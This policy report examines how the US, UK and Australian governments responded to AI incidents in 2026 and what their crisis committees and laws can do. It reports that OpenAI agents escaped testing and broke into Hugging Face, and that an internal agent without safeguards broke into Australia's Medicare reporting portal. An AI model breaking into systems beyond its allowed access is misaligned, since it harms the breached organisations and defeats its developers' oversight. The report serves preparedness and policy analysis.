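The order gave the Treasury the lasting job of running a clearinghouse in which AI companies and infrastructure operators look for software flaws, confirm them and decide which to patch first. In an attack, operators would already know where to send a suspected flaw. But responsibility was still divided among the Treasury, the NSA and the Commerce Department, which used export controls to restrict a frontier model within weeks.

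### The break-in at Hugging Face

The companies' side of the July incident is well documented, but it is still not established when the federal government learned of the break-in, which agency led the response, or what that agency did in the first days.

The companies' dates narrow down when the federal government learned of the intrusion and its cause. If the law enforcement bodies that Hugging Face had contacted by 16 July included the FBI, part of the government knew about an intrusion at least three days before OpenAI noticed anything suspicious, but did not know whose agents were responsible. The government must have learned the cause within a day or so of OpenAI learning it, if only from the company's public disclosure on 21 July. Most of the delay came before OpenAI recognised the agents as its own.

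It is also unestablished whether the FBI and CISA formed a Unified Coordination Group, as PPD-41 allows.

Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that by 5 August members of Congress were attacking the administration's "ad-hoc" AI strategy and that the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures. Two days later, Tucker's *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (2026) described a new process that could influence how companies develop and use advanced AI, though many of its details were confidential. Secrecy may keep useful information from attackers, but it also prevents companies outside the process, which may well include victims, from knowing what help to expect.

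At the end of September, ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, Trump brought AI executives to the White House and said they had signed a voluntary accord. He asked them for "tremendous self-policing". The accord depends on companies noticing when their own systems misbehave, which was the slowest step in July. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that signatories of an August letter on cyber defence had predicted that attackers would use AI in more attacks, and more complicated ones, in the following months.

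### The encryption warning

The government knew about the encryption problem long before the public did. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that private talks began in the summer. At least three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google) told the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing centre that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

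The administration asked the companies to pause this work. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal it. It is unclear whether every company agreed.

This part of the response went fairly well. The companies came forward to the agency that has the government's best codebreakers, and the secret was kept for months. Officials also asked for a pause before anyone had been harmed, though a request works only if companies choose to comply.

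In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the two companies had separately found the weaknesses "in recent months" and had "promptly reported" them. The companies are keeping the exact dates secret, so outsiders cannot check how quickly they reported the weaknesses. The summer talks were about progress in general, and the specific weaknesses may have come up later. If the companies had reported them by the end of summer, officials had at least ten weeks to prepare before the public warning of 2 December.

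The public part of the response was much less orderly. On Monday 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind new "post-quantum" standards meant to withstand quantum computers. Outside cryptographers judged that it did not threaten encryption in use. The attack was also unrelated to the secret findings, but many people confused the two.

On the Wednesday, the NSA told operators of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption. It listed several encryption methods to find and remove but did not say whether anyone had broken them, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. The same day, the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office assessed in a joint statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight large technology companies backed the call to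 speed up. Paoletto, in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, quotes a cryptography researcher who was surprised that the NSA had issued such a warning at all.

The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), an article in a small newsletter, notes that the NSA's separate notice called the discoveries "a significant threat". Readers had to work out for themselves that both descriptions could be true. Spies can record encrypted messages now and read them years later, so a weakness that nobody can yet exploit already matters for military secrets that must be kept for years, but bank customers have much less to fear in the short term.

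NIST, the agency responsible for civilian encryption standards, said almost nothing. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that it published one short statement late on 3 December, which named no algorithms and seemed to address only Anthropic's published work. He understands that the experts who knew the details had promised to keep them secret. Others were left to guess. The chief executive of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, advised people to assume that both main kinds of web encryption were affected. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the warnings and called the matter a strategic priority rather than an emergency.

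*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) recounts that cryptocurrencies plunged and cybersecurity shares soared. On Saturday 5 December, three days after the first warning, the companies and the administration put out coordinated statements to calm people. "Bank accounts are not being drained," one official told reporters.

VandeHei reports that the NSA issued its warning sooner than even the companies had expected, which may explain some of the confusion. But the government had been discussing the subject since the summer, and could have had a plain explanation ready for NIST to publish at the same time as the warning. COBR's staff keep a single account of the facts to prevent this kind of confusion. In Washington, the National Security Council's staff routinely works to keep agencies from contradicting one another.

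The episode also raises the question of whether the NSA is a suitable lead. VandeHei considers it the only federal agency with the skills and staff for an encryption crisis, and he calls the handling of this one smart and proactive. He also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes slows their release, which he likens to "a secret regulatory regime".

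Soghoian is more suspicious because the NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. If it already knew of such a weakness, it might have wanted to keep it secret and exploit it. He does not claim that the NSA did know, but he argues that people outside the intelligence agencies should help decide when to disclose. The government has a process for weighing secrecy against safety when it finds a software flaw, but he thinks this process probably does not cover flaws in the mathematics itself. The NSA is the right agency to judge how serious such a finding is, but it should not decide alone what to tell the public.

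### How long each step took

The table sets out the intervals as far as they are known.

| Episode | From discovery to government knowledge | From government knowledge to action | Who led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos, April | Unclear, but Bessent and Vance were questioning companies before the release | Bessent called in bank chiefs on the day of the announcement; the executive order followed a month or two later | Bessent, then the White House |
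| Hugging Face, July | Two days at most from OpenAI's first suspicion to its public disclosure, but up to 13 days from the agents' first reaching the internet | Unestablished for the first days; a voluntary accord came after ten weeks | Unestablished |
| Encryption, summer to December | "Promptly", by the companies' account; the dates are secret | The pause request has no public date; the public warning came at least ten weeks after talks began | The NSA |

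There is no public record of the National Security Council meeting about the encryption findings, and Horizon's account of Mythos mentions no Council meeting. The federal response to Hugging Face is unclear, including whether the Council met over it. The Council could still have met about these episodes in private. On 2 October, senior Cabinet members spent hours at Camp David discussing the Iran war and the fighting in Yemen, and the administration did not announce the meeting, according to Political Wire's *Trump's Top National Security Aides Meet Secretly* (2026). Bessent and Vance are both members of the Council, so some of its business may also have happened in conversation.

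### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. A few days earlier, he had ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official correspondence. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, which reports to Trump and Wiles (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026).

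Riley (2026), in *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar*, lists the others:

- The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer.
- Vance, Bessent and Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, are due to serve as members.
- Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Sacks advise from outside government.

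Several of these people would be useful in an emergency. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, and VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden work on AI almost certainly helped him get the job. Clayton's office leads intelligence support under PPD-41. Kupor's agency is responsible for creating a reserve of outside AI experts. Vance, Bessent and Hegseth belong to the National Security Council, and Clayton normally attends its meetings, so news could pass quickly between the two bodies.

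The published names include neither CISA nor Marco Rubio, although Rubio, as National Security Advisor, is the person who can call the principals together.

Under its charter, the Force must "develop plans for responding to SI-enabled threats to our society", prevent overregulation and stop companies from capturing their regulators. The plans would fill a gap, because neither the Council's rules nor the cyber directive contains a plan written for AI.

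At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the Force adopted the charter and agreed to commission a report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists the report's three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and control of and accountability for models. The third could cover a loss of control, for which neither Britain nor the United States has a clear lead agency.

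The Force has until 12 February 2027, 120 days after its charter was adopted, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on how the government handles the disclosure of security breaches. It will then recommend how agencies can respond better with their existing powers. The report could be valuable because nobody has publicly established how the government handled the disclosure in July.

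So far the Force looks much more like a policy review than a crisis body. It took 11 days to hold its first meeting. Trump wants it to consult consumers, religious organisations and public interest groups, which makes sense over four months but could not be done overnight. Press accounts mention no duty officer, no threshold for calling an urgent meeting and no power to give agencies orders. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes Clayton's new job as leading broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy.

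During the encryption week, the agencies issued the notices of 2 December, but Clayton made the statement that the White House circulated on the 5th, urging AI companies to act responsibly and keep cooperating with the government. He had become one of the government's main voices in something close to a crisis. In a faster crisis, that could cause trouble, because an AI company with an escaped model might reasonably ring the "AI czar" first, and his office would need to pass the call on to the FBI and CISA within minutes.

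If the Force writes response plans, somebody else will probably have to carry them out. It would be simplest to give the plans to the Council's staff and the Situation Room, which operate day and night. It is unclear whether the Force will continue after it reports.

### Who the testers answer to

In an emergency, the White House would also need people who can examine an AI model. The Commerce Department's testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has such people, but it has become unclear who the centre reports to.

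In October the White House was planning to bring in three of the centre's senior officials, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by the news site The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

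The Associated Press gave a slightly different account on 8 November in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), published by ABC News. Two former officials told the AP that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously to protect people who still work there. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

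Critics fear that political staff could change or withhold the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in charge of such work. If the testers found that a popular American model gave real help to someone making a pathogen, a White House aide worried about the company's share price, or about falling behind China, might soften the summary before the president saw it. Outsiders would now find this harder to notice because the centre has stopped publishing its safety reports. Congress began asking in August why the centre had stopped.

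Others think that moving closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, both of which it badly needs. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In April it hired a director who left within days, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute is now filling in.

A short chain would also be faster. A finding would normally go from the centre to its parent institute, then to the commerce secretary, who is not a regular member of the Council. A direct line to the White House would skip both steps. On a weekend that could save several hours, which is long enough for a fast-spreading problem to double.

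An informal line is a poor way to get that speed, though. A tester with an alarming result at 3am needs to know exactly whom to call, and an arrangement that depends on personal requests may not survive a change of staff. Cairncross, for one, is already leaving. A short written rule could keep most of the benefit and reduce the risk. It would have testers send urgent results to the Situation Room unedited the same day. Political staff would still decide how to respond, but the testers would keep control of the technical conclusions.

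### Flexibility, or nobody in charge

This improvisation arguably had advantages. Bessent could act within a day because he had a direct line to the banks, and the AI companies took their mathematics to the NSA because it has the mathematicians. If Washington had appointed a single lead for AI emergencies in 2025, it might well have chosen the testing centre, which spent much of 2026 without a permanent director. A rigid plan would probably have left out the Treasury. Horizon points out that few observers would have predicted the Treasury's role six months earlier, and describes power in the White House as somewhat informal and quick to shift.

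The less generous reading is that a different person is in charge at each alarm and has to learn the job while it is under way. There is also good evidence for this, since in December several agencies described the same findings in different terms despite having had months to agree on what to say. Experience from one episode may not help in the next. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, expects AI to cause a similar shock in biology soon. Horizon notes that many people doubt this, but if he is right, Bessent's contacts at the banks will be of little use.

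The evidence that Washington can improvise well comes from Mythos and the early, private stage of the encryption case. In both, the companies knew what they had and the government had time to find the right people. In the July incident, the company responsible did not know about it for twelve days, and the federal response is the least clear of the three. So there is no good evidence yet that Washington can improvise well when it has only hours.

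The second reading is the safer one to plan on for a fast emergency. Clayton, Rubio, the NSA's director, the FBI and CISA could each reasonably think that an escaped model was their problem or someone else's. Appointing an owner would still allow the kind of improvisation that worked in April, because the owner would take the first call, alert the others and hand the lead to whoever turned out to be best placed. Trump could appoint one with a signature, and the Force's report in February would be a natural occasion.

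## The British response to AI incidents in 2026

The British government's main test of the year came in late November, when attackers tried to get into the computer systems of the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). It pays the state pension and most working-age benefits, and spends more than any other department. Ministers had spent the previous four months moving the government's AI staff to the centre of Whitehall. They had also begun work on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which they had announced only six weeks earlier.

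### The attack on the benefits system

The first sign of the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) came on the night of Thursday 26 November, according to ABC News' *UK's biggest-spending government department hit by a cyberattack* (2026). By Friday the DWP had taken several online services down as a precaution. *British government takes services offline following ‘cyber incident’* (Martin, 2026) reported that the department was investigating with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, which coordinates cyber defence across departments. At that stage the DWP called it only a "cyber incident". On Saturday it confirmed a deliberate attack, which it described as an attempt to gain unauthorised access.

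According to Semblen's *UK DWP cyber-attack*, a compilation of press coverage, the services that went down included the online services for pensions, Universal Credit (the main working-age benefit) and applications for the disability benefit PIP. Tell Us Once, which people use to report a death to several parts of government at once, also went down.

The systems were still offline on Sunday, when a senior minister warned that government services could face further attacks (McKeon, 2026, *Cyber attacks could become more frequent, minister warns after DWP incident*). On Monday the department put 600 extra staff on its phone lines. Universal Credit came back on Wednesday 2 December, six days after the attack, but the pensions and PIP services did not. On Thursday Peters (2026) reported in *Universal Credit is back online, but the DWP warns of more disruption* that access might be intermittent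 at first. The same day Lilian Greenwood, answering for the department, told an MP that it was still restoring services and had not estimated the cost (UK Parliament, 2026, *Department for Work and Pensions*).

The first defensive step was quick because the department was switching off its own services and needed nobody else's consent. If an escaped model were running on rented servers, the government would not be able to switch them off itself.

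Benefit and pension payments continued throughout, which limited the harm. DWP insiders told the Guardian that Friday's payments would have gone out earlier in the week, so timing may have helped at first. If the attackers had stopped the payment system itself, officials might have had a day or two before people began to go without money for rent and food.

### How sure ministers were about AI

On Monday 30 November Andy Burnham, the prime minister, told the Liaison Committee, a panel of MPs that scrutinises his work, that the speed and nature of the activity indicated an attack enabled by AI tools. Later in the same answer he went further and said "we are confirming that it was an AI-enabled attack". *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) notes that other government statements that day were more careful. Downing Street said only that the speed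 and nature of the attack "suggested" AI tools. Pat McFadden, the work and pensions secretary, told the Commons that his department believed the attack was deliberate, malicious and enabled by AI.

Downing Street's wording fits the public evidence best. Speed alone is a weak sign of AI, because ordinary malware can also be very fast. WannaCry, which did not use a language model, reached dozens of NHS trusts within a day in 2017. Investigators may well have better evidence, such as logs showing how the intruder reacted to obstacles, but the government has not published any or named the agency that made the assessment.

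Burnham also did not say what the AI had done. If a person used a model to find a weakness or write some code, responders can mostly treat the incident as a normal cyberattack by a faster attacker. If an agent carried out most of the intrusion by itself, they would want to know whether the agent was still running somewhere, which model it used and whether that model's developer could cut it off.

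McFadden's description of the DWP attack as "deliberate" deserves some caution too. Hugging Face's engineers thought they were facing an attacker in July, until OpenAI recognised the agents as its own. There is no sign that the DWP attack began in a laboratory test, but the government had not named a suspect. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said on 2 December that nobody yet knew whether a foreign state was responsible.

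The three versions did little harm because the services were already offline. Such differences could do more harm if the government were asking companies to act. A cloud provider that heard "confirmed" from the prime minister and "suggested" from his office would have to decide which to believe before it disconnected a customer. COBR's single account of the facts could prevent this if it recorded how confident officials were in each claim and who had assessed it.

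### Whether COBR met

There is no known public record of a COBR meeting over the attack. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office's account of 30 November, does not mention one, and neither Martin nor ABC News reported one. Officials could still have met as COBR(O) without an announcement. It is also unclear which of the NCSC's six categories applied.

Under the Amber Book's thresholds, officials could have defended either choice. The outage was national and drew heavy press attention, and millions of people depend on the department. But payments continued, the trouble seemed confined to one department, and there is no sign that the DWP had stopped coping. The manual's advice to activate when in doubt would slightly favour a meeting. In 2017 ministers met over WannaCry within about a day, but by then hospitals were turning patients away.

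The stronger reason for a meeting would have been to check whether the attack was part of something larger. On Friday the prime minister's office saw no evidence that anyone had targeted other departments. But British meat suppliers had recently reported fridges heating up overnight after hackers attacked software that supermarkets use across Europe. Nobody has reported a link between the two attacks. If one attacker had been behind both, the first reports would have gone separately to benefits officials and food officials, and somebody at the centre of government would have had to connect them.

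After the attack, Burnham ordered an urgent investigation into its cause, an expert-led review by the DWP of the lessons for other departments, and a rapid review of every department's cyber defences, which the cabinet secretary will commission. Martin found it unclear how the urgent investigation differed from what normally happens after such an incident. The review of cyber defences overlaps with the government's January plan for its own cybersecurity, in which it admitted that its approach had failed and that it could not meet its 2030 target for protecting all government organisations from known weaknesses.

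A separate National Cyber Action Plan is due on 9 December after repeated delays. It is meant to protect businesses and the public from criminals and hostile states, so it may be less useful to a department like the DWP.

### Four changes at the centre

Burnham's government has changed who handles AI twice since the summer. In July it closed the science and technology department, which had been the natural candidate to lead in an AI emergency, and moved much of its work into a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. That office also contains No 10 and the core functions of the Cabinet Office, presumably including COBR's staff. The government's 24 July announcement, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, covers the first three changes in the table. The fourth came on 30 November, during the DWP outage.

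| Change | What it is for | What it could add in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| AI Taskforce, chaired by Lord Vallance | Directing the government's AI strategy, raising growth and spreading AI through public services | Knowledge of where departments use AI, and contacts in companies |
| A seat at Cabinet for the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan | Putting AI into the Cabinet's discussions | A minister who already knows the subject |
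| AI Security Institute moved to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet | Testing advanced models and advising on their risks | Specialists who can examine a model |
| AI Cabinet committee, chaired by the prime minister | Pursuing the benefits of AI while managing it safely | Decisions that bind every department |

Vallance has unusually relevant experience because he presented worrying figures to ministers as chief scientific adviser during Covid-19. But he no longer holds that post, and he also chairs a programme to develop the area between Oxford and Cambridge.

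The Taskforce's chain of command is a little crowded. Vallance chairs it and reports to the prime minister. Narayan leads it. It reports to Narayan and to Antonia Romeo, the cabinet secretary, and sits with Louise Haigh, the first secretary of state. According to Coleman and Lawrence in *The new AI taskforce should have one mission*, Ollie Ilott, a founding director of the AI Security Institute, is to head it. This arrangement may work well for a strategy that takes years, but an AI company with an escaped model could reasonably ring any of these people, and an hour might pass before the call reached the COBR Unit.

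The institute's move shortens the reporting line from its testers to the prime minister. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), briefed him directly on the growing risks of advanced AI. The letter is dated Sunday 29 November, and No 10 published it the next day. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the letter's warning that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. Testers who can warn the prime minister over a weekend are better placed than their American counterparts, whose reporting lines had become informal by November.

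Outsiders may find it harder to tell which department the institute belongs to. On 30 November the footer of its web page still described it as part of the abolished science department. This matters little in ordinary times, but in an overnight emergency a foreign official or a small AI company might start there to find the right contact.

### Which of them could run an emergency

COBR seems better placed than the AI Cabinet committee to handle an AI emergency. The prime minister chairs the committee and departments have to follow its decisions, but COBR can already bring the same people together, and it has a watch, a secretariat and a routine for assembling the facts. The Prime Minister's Office announced the committee without naming its other members or explaining how fast it could meet. If the committee met during an emergency, it would probably have to borrow COBR's staff, and ministers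 would be discussing the same problem in both places.

The committee would be more useful before and after an emergency than during one. Beforehand, it could name a lead for AI and decide what officials may do without waiting for ministers. Afterwards, it could take over from COBR, which had no successor ready in 2020.

Narayan's seat at Cabinet gives him a voice there but no new legal powers or crisis staff. He could attend COBR as the minister who understands the subject. He would be less suitable as its chair because he would be checking his own earlier decisions, as Hancock was in 2020.

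The reorganisation makes that problem harder to solve. The Cabinet Office usually checks the lead department's work, but AI strategy now sits in the same office as the core of the Cabinet Office, so the centre could end up leading the response and checking its own work. One way to avoid this would be to appoint a chair from a department with no stake in AI policy, perhaps the home secretary.

The AI Security Institute has the most relevant knowledge, but its job is to test models and advise, and it cannot give departments orders. Its access to models also depends partly on the US government. Coleman and Lawrence note that the institute was among the few organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos before its release, and that American export controls cut it off in June. The controls restricted British access for three weeks. If agents built on an American model were running out of control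 on British servers, the institute might need American permission to examine the model properly. The US government would have good reasons to agree quickly in a shared emergency, but British officials would first have to find a US official with the authority to approve the request.

COBR therefore remains the obvious body to run an AI emergency in Britain, with the institute's specialists in its situation cell. Romeo, the cabinet secretary, is the most useful link between the old arrangements and the new ones. The Taskforce reports to her, and under the Amber Book she acts as the senior official in a crisis when no one else is the clear choice. She could tell the Taskforce and the institute now to pass any urgent call from an AI company straight to the COBR Unit.

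Burnham has some direct contacts at AI companies. On Saturday 28 November, while DWP systems were down, he spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and he planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI in the following days. No 10 said he asked them about their research, the pace of progress and what governments should do. Such calls would help if a company was slow to cooperate. They would be less useful for finding out what an AI agent was doing, because a chief executive would have to ask the company's engineers.

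### The October work on AI agents

The government had already warned on 12 October, in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), that a major incident involving AI agents could move faster and spread wider than the incidents governments are designed to handle. It said that meeting this challenge would take new expertise and capabilities. It had begun working with the NCSC and the AI Security Institute on how to respond.

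This admission is significant because the Cabinet Office is responsible for COBR. The warning points to two different weaknesses. A fast incident could outpace ministers, who may meet only once a day. A wide one could hit a dozen departments at once, leaving no obvious candidate for the lead department that the British model relies on. More frequent meetings would help with a fast incident but do little for a wide one.

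The NCSC and the institute are well suited to do this job together. The NCSC has full-time incident responders and an established way of judging how serious an intrusion is. The institute's staff know how models behave and what a developer's account of a model should contain. Together they could tell COBR most of what it would need to know in the first hours of an escape, if some of the institute's staff were on call at weekends.

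It is unclear when the work will finish, or whether anyone used it during the DWP attack. The department named the NCSC and the Government Cyber Coordination Centre as its partners but not the AI Security Institute, though the institute may have helped privately. If it did not, officials missed a good chance to test the arrangement on a real case, since ministers suspected AI was involved and the damage was limited.

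The October announcement also included a plan to look at how companies could identify and report near misses, meaning incidents that could have caused serious harm but did not. OpenAI fixed a compromised service in early July, days before its agents escaped through another flaw. A report at that point might have prompted someone outside the company to ask whether the tests should restart. The government was also exploring whether to cover loss of control in its pending Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.

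In two pilots, officials had already used advanced AI to find and fix more than a thousand potential weaknesses in government systems, and ministers decided to extend the programme. The Budget later provided £500 million for testing advanced models, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, on top of an earlier £200 million. It is unclear whether any of this money will pay for people to respond during an emergency.

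### Adoption or preparedness

The Taskforce's published remit is mostly about using AI. It is meant to help the economy grow, improve public services and spread AI across the public sector. It is modelled on the Vaccine Taskforce of 2020, a small unit that answered to the prime minister. The July announcement mentions security only in passing, for instance in Narayan's remark that a place at the Cabinet table would help to "secure our country".

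Coleman and Lawrence, one of whom is a former Treasury adviser, think this is too modest. They accept that the civil service could easily gain a lot from AI, but argue that a taskforce that only persuaded officials to use chatbots a little more would have failed. They want the taskforce's single mission to be securing Britain's long-term access to advanced AI by the end of this parliament. Their main evidence is the export controls of June, when British users lost access to Anthropic's best models at a few hours' notice.

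Their proposals are more about bargaining power than emergencies, but several would help in an emergency. They want enough computing capacity under British control to keep critical services running if foreign models become unavailable. They also want public systems that can switch between suppliers, with freely available models as a fallback. Hugging Face needed such a fallback in July. COBR could also shut down a dangerous model much more easily if hospitals could switch to another within an hour.

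The proposal would also give the Taskforce strong powers, including its own budget, faster approval from ministers and the right to direct departments that hold up progress. Those powers would be useful for building data centres, but in an emergency they could leave a department with conflicting instructions from the Taskforce and COBR.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, made a more direct case for preparedness in a report on AI emergencies in September 2025, ten months before the Taskforce existed. Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* quotes its finding that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis". The think tank also criticised the reliance on voluntary commitments from AI companies. Neither faster AI adoption nor more bargaining power would give ministers the powers they lack, such as the power to order a shutdown.

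Adopting AI can also improve preparedness. Officials used it to find a thousand weaknesses, and those who use models every day should be quicker to notice when one behaves oddly. But wider use makes a shutdown more disruptive. If most job centres and hospitals relied on one model, COBR would hesitate much longer before asking the developer to turn it off.

The Taskforce should probably not be in charge during an emergency, because ministers judge it by how widely the public sector uses AI. Even with honest staff, it would have an interest in keeping a popular model running. It could be more useful beforehand, by requiring each department that adopts a model to record what would stop working without it and how long staff could manage by hand. COBR would need that list within the first hour, and the Taskforce is the body best placed to compile it.

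## The laws that decide what a crisis committee can learn and order

Crisis committees depend on the law for information about an emergency and for the power to give companies orders. Neither Britain nor the United States has a national law written to make AI developers report emergencies, though two American states have laws of this kind.

### Reporting deadlines

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most advanced models. Under the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database, a developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours. According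 to Parsers VC's *UK Cyber Security Bill*, the UK's pending Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require organisations to report major incidents within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 72.

The table shows how much a steadily doubling harm would grow before each deadline.

| Rule | Deadline | Growth if harm doubles every 24 hours | Growth if harm doubles every 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
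| California, usual rule | 15 days | 32,768 times | 32 times |
| New York | 72 hours | 8 times | 2 times |
| UK Bill, first notice | 24 hours | 2 times | 1.3 times |
| California, imminent danger | 24 hours | 2 times | 1.3 times |

California's usual deadline is far too long for a committee trying to stop an incident, though it suits an office learning from past ones. None of the deadlines starts until somebody notices the incident.

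The definition of an incident may matter even more than the deadline. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, and an analysis for the California State Assembly describes such a risk as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The theft of a model's weights counts only if someone is hurt or killed as a result, so a developer that found its best model copied to a foreign server might have nothing to report. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it could have qualified only under a further category, for models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. The 24-hour rule does not add to the incidents that must be reported, because it covers only those that already count as critical.

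California's reports also go to a state office, which may pass them to the federal government but does not have to. Before sharing them, the office must seriously consider trade secrets and security. Officials in the Situation Room could therefore learn of an emergency late even if the developer obeyed the law.

The British Bill mainly covers organisations that provide essential or digital services. If a runaway AI agent broke into a hospital's systems, the hospital would have to report it, but the Bill wouldn't require a report from the agent's developer, who might understand the incident much better. To narrow this gap, the government proposed an amendment on 19 October to help it understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Regulations would set out the details after consultation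 with industry. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects that the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products.

### The Medicare portal

A breach in Australia shows how late a warning can arrive when no law sets a deadline. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament in November.

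Early on 19 June, Australian time, OpenAI was using an internal agent, without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a health statistics agency, then broke into a reporting service for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or kept its access.

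The company found the breach while reviewing billions of training and test runs after the Hugging Face break-in. Its security team had documented it by 12 August. At 2:42am Canberra time on 10 September, the company emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare, at a public address for reporting security flaws. Staff checked that inbox once a day. They opened the email the next afternoon, a Friday, and began testing the claim on Monday.

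| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody notices the breach | 19 June to 12 August | 54 days |
| OpenAI knows but does not tell Australia | 12 August to 10 September | 29 days |
| The warning travels from the inbox to the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 days |

The news also took nine days to reach Australia's cyber security coordinator and its AI Safety Institute. Services Australia did not ask OpenAI for details until 22 September, according to *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), an article on Bot Mutiny, a site that collects reports of AI misbehaviour. Earlier that month, the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Marles said Altman did not mention the breach.

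OpenAI wanted to finish its investigation before giving a full account, but later accepted that it should have shared its early findings. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises for both the breach and how it responded. A company with lawyers and a reputation to protect is naturally inclined to wait for a complete picture, so a legal deadline for an incomplete first report is useful.

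If a 24-hour deadline had applied from 12 August, the email would have arrived four weeks earlier. Under California's 15-day deadline it would have arrived two weeks earlier, but this breach would probably not have met California's definition of a critical incident. No reporting deadline would have shortened the 54 days before anyone noticed anything.

The delay seems to have done little extra damage, because the agent had stopped. If it had been spreading, the nine-day delay inside the Australian government alone would have been disastrous. A reporting law therefore needs to name an office that is staffed all night, such as the COBR Unit's watch or the Situation Room. The breach has since led to an Australian taskforce and a rapid review by government agencies, and has strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027.

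### British emergency regulations

Once a committee knows about an emergency, it may still need to make a company act. In Britain the broadest power is in Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets ministers make temporary laws. They must be satisfied on three points:

- An emergency has happened, is happening or is about to happen.
- New rules are necessary to prevent, control or limit it, because existing laws might be too slow or too weak.
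- The need is urgent.

An emergency here means an event that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or a war or act of terrorism that threatens serious damage to national security. Human welfare includes lives, health care, property, transport, communications and supplies of money, food, water and energy. An AI-driven attack on hospitals, the release of a pathogen, or a loss of control of an AI that threatened the phone network would clearly qualify. The theft of a model by a foreign intelligence service is harder to fit under the definition, because spying is neither war nor terrorism. Ministers would have to argue that the thief was about to cause one of the listed harms.

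The King normally makes emergency regulations on ministers' advice. If waiting for this would cause serious delay, the prime minister or another senior minister can make them alone. Government lawyers would write the text, probably led by the department that needed the power. The minister must declare that the regulations are proportionate and compatible with human rights.

Ministers must put emergency regulations before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable, and the regulations lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them. A minister could therefore have a model switched off on a Saturday night and face a vote the following week. Parliament can also amend or cancel the regulations. Even if approved, they lapse after 30 days, although ministers can make new ones.

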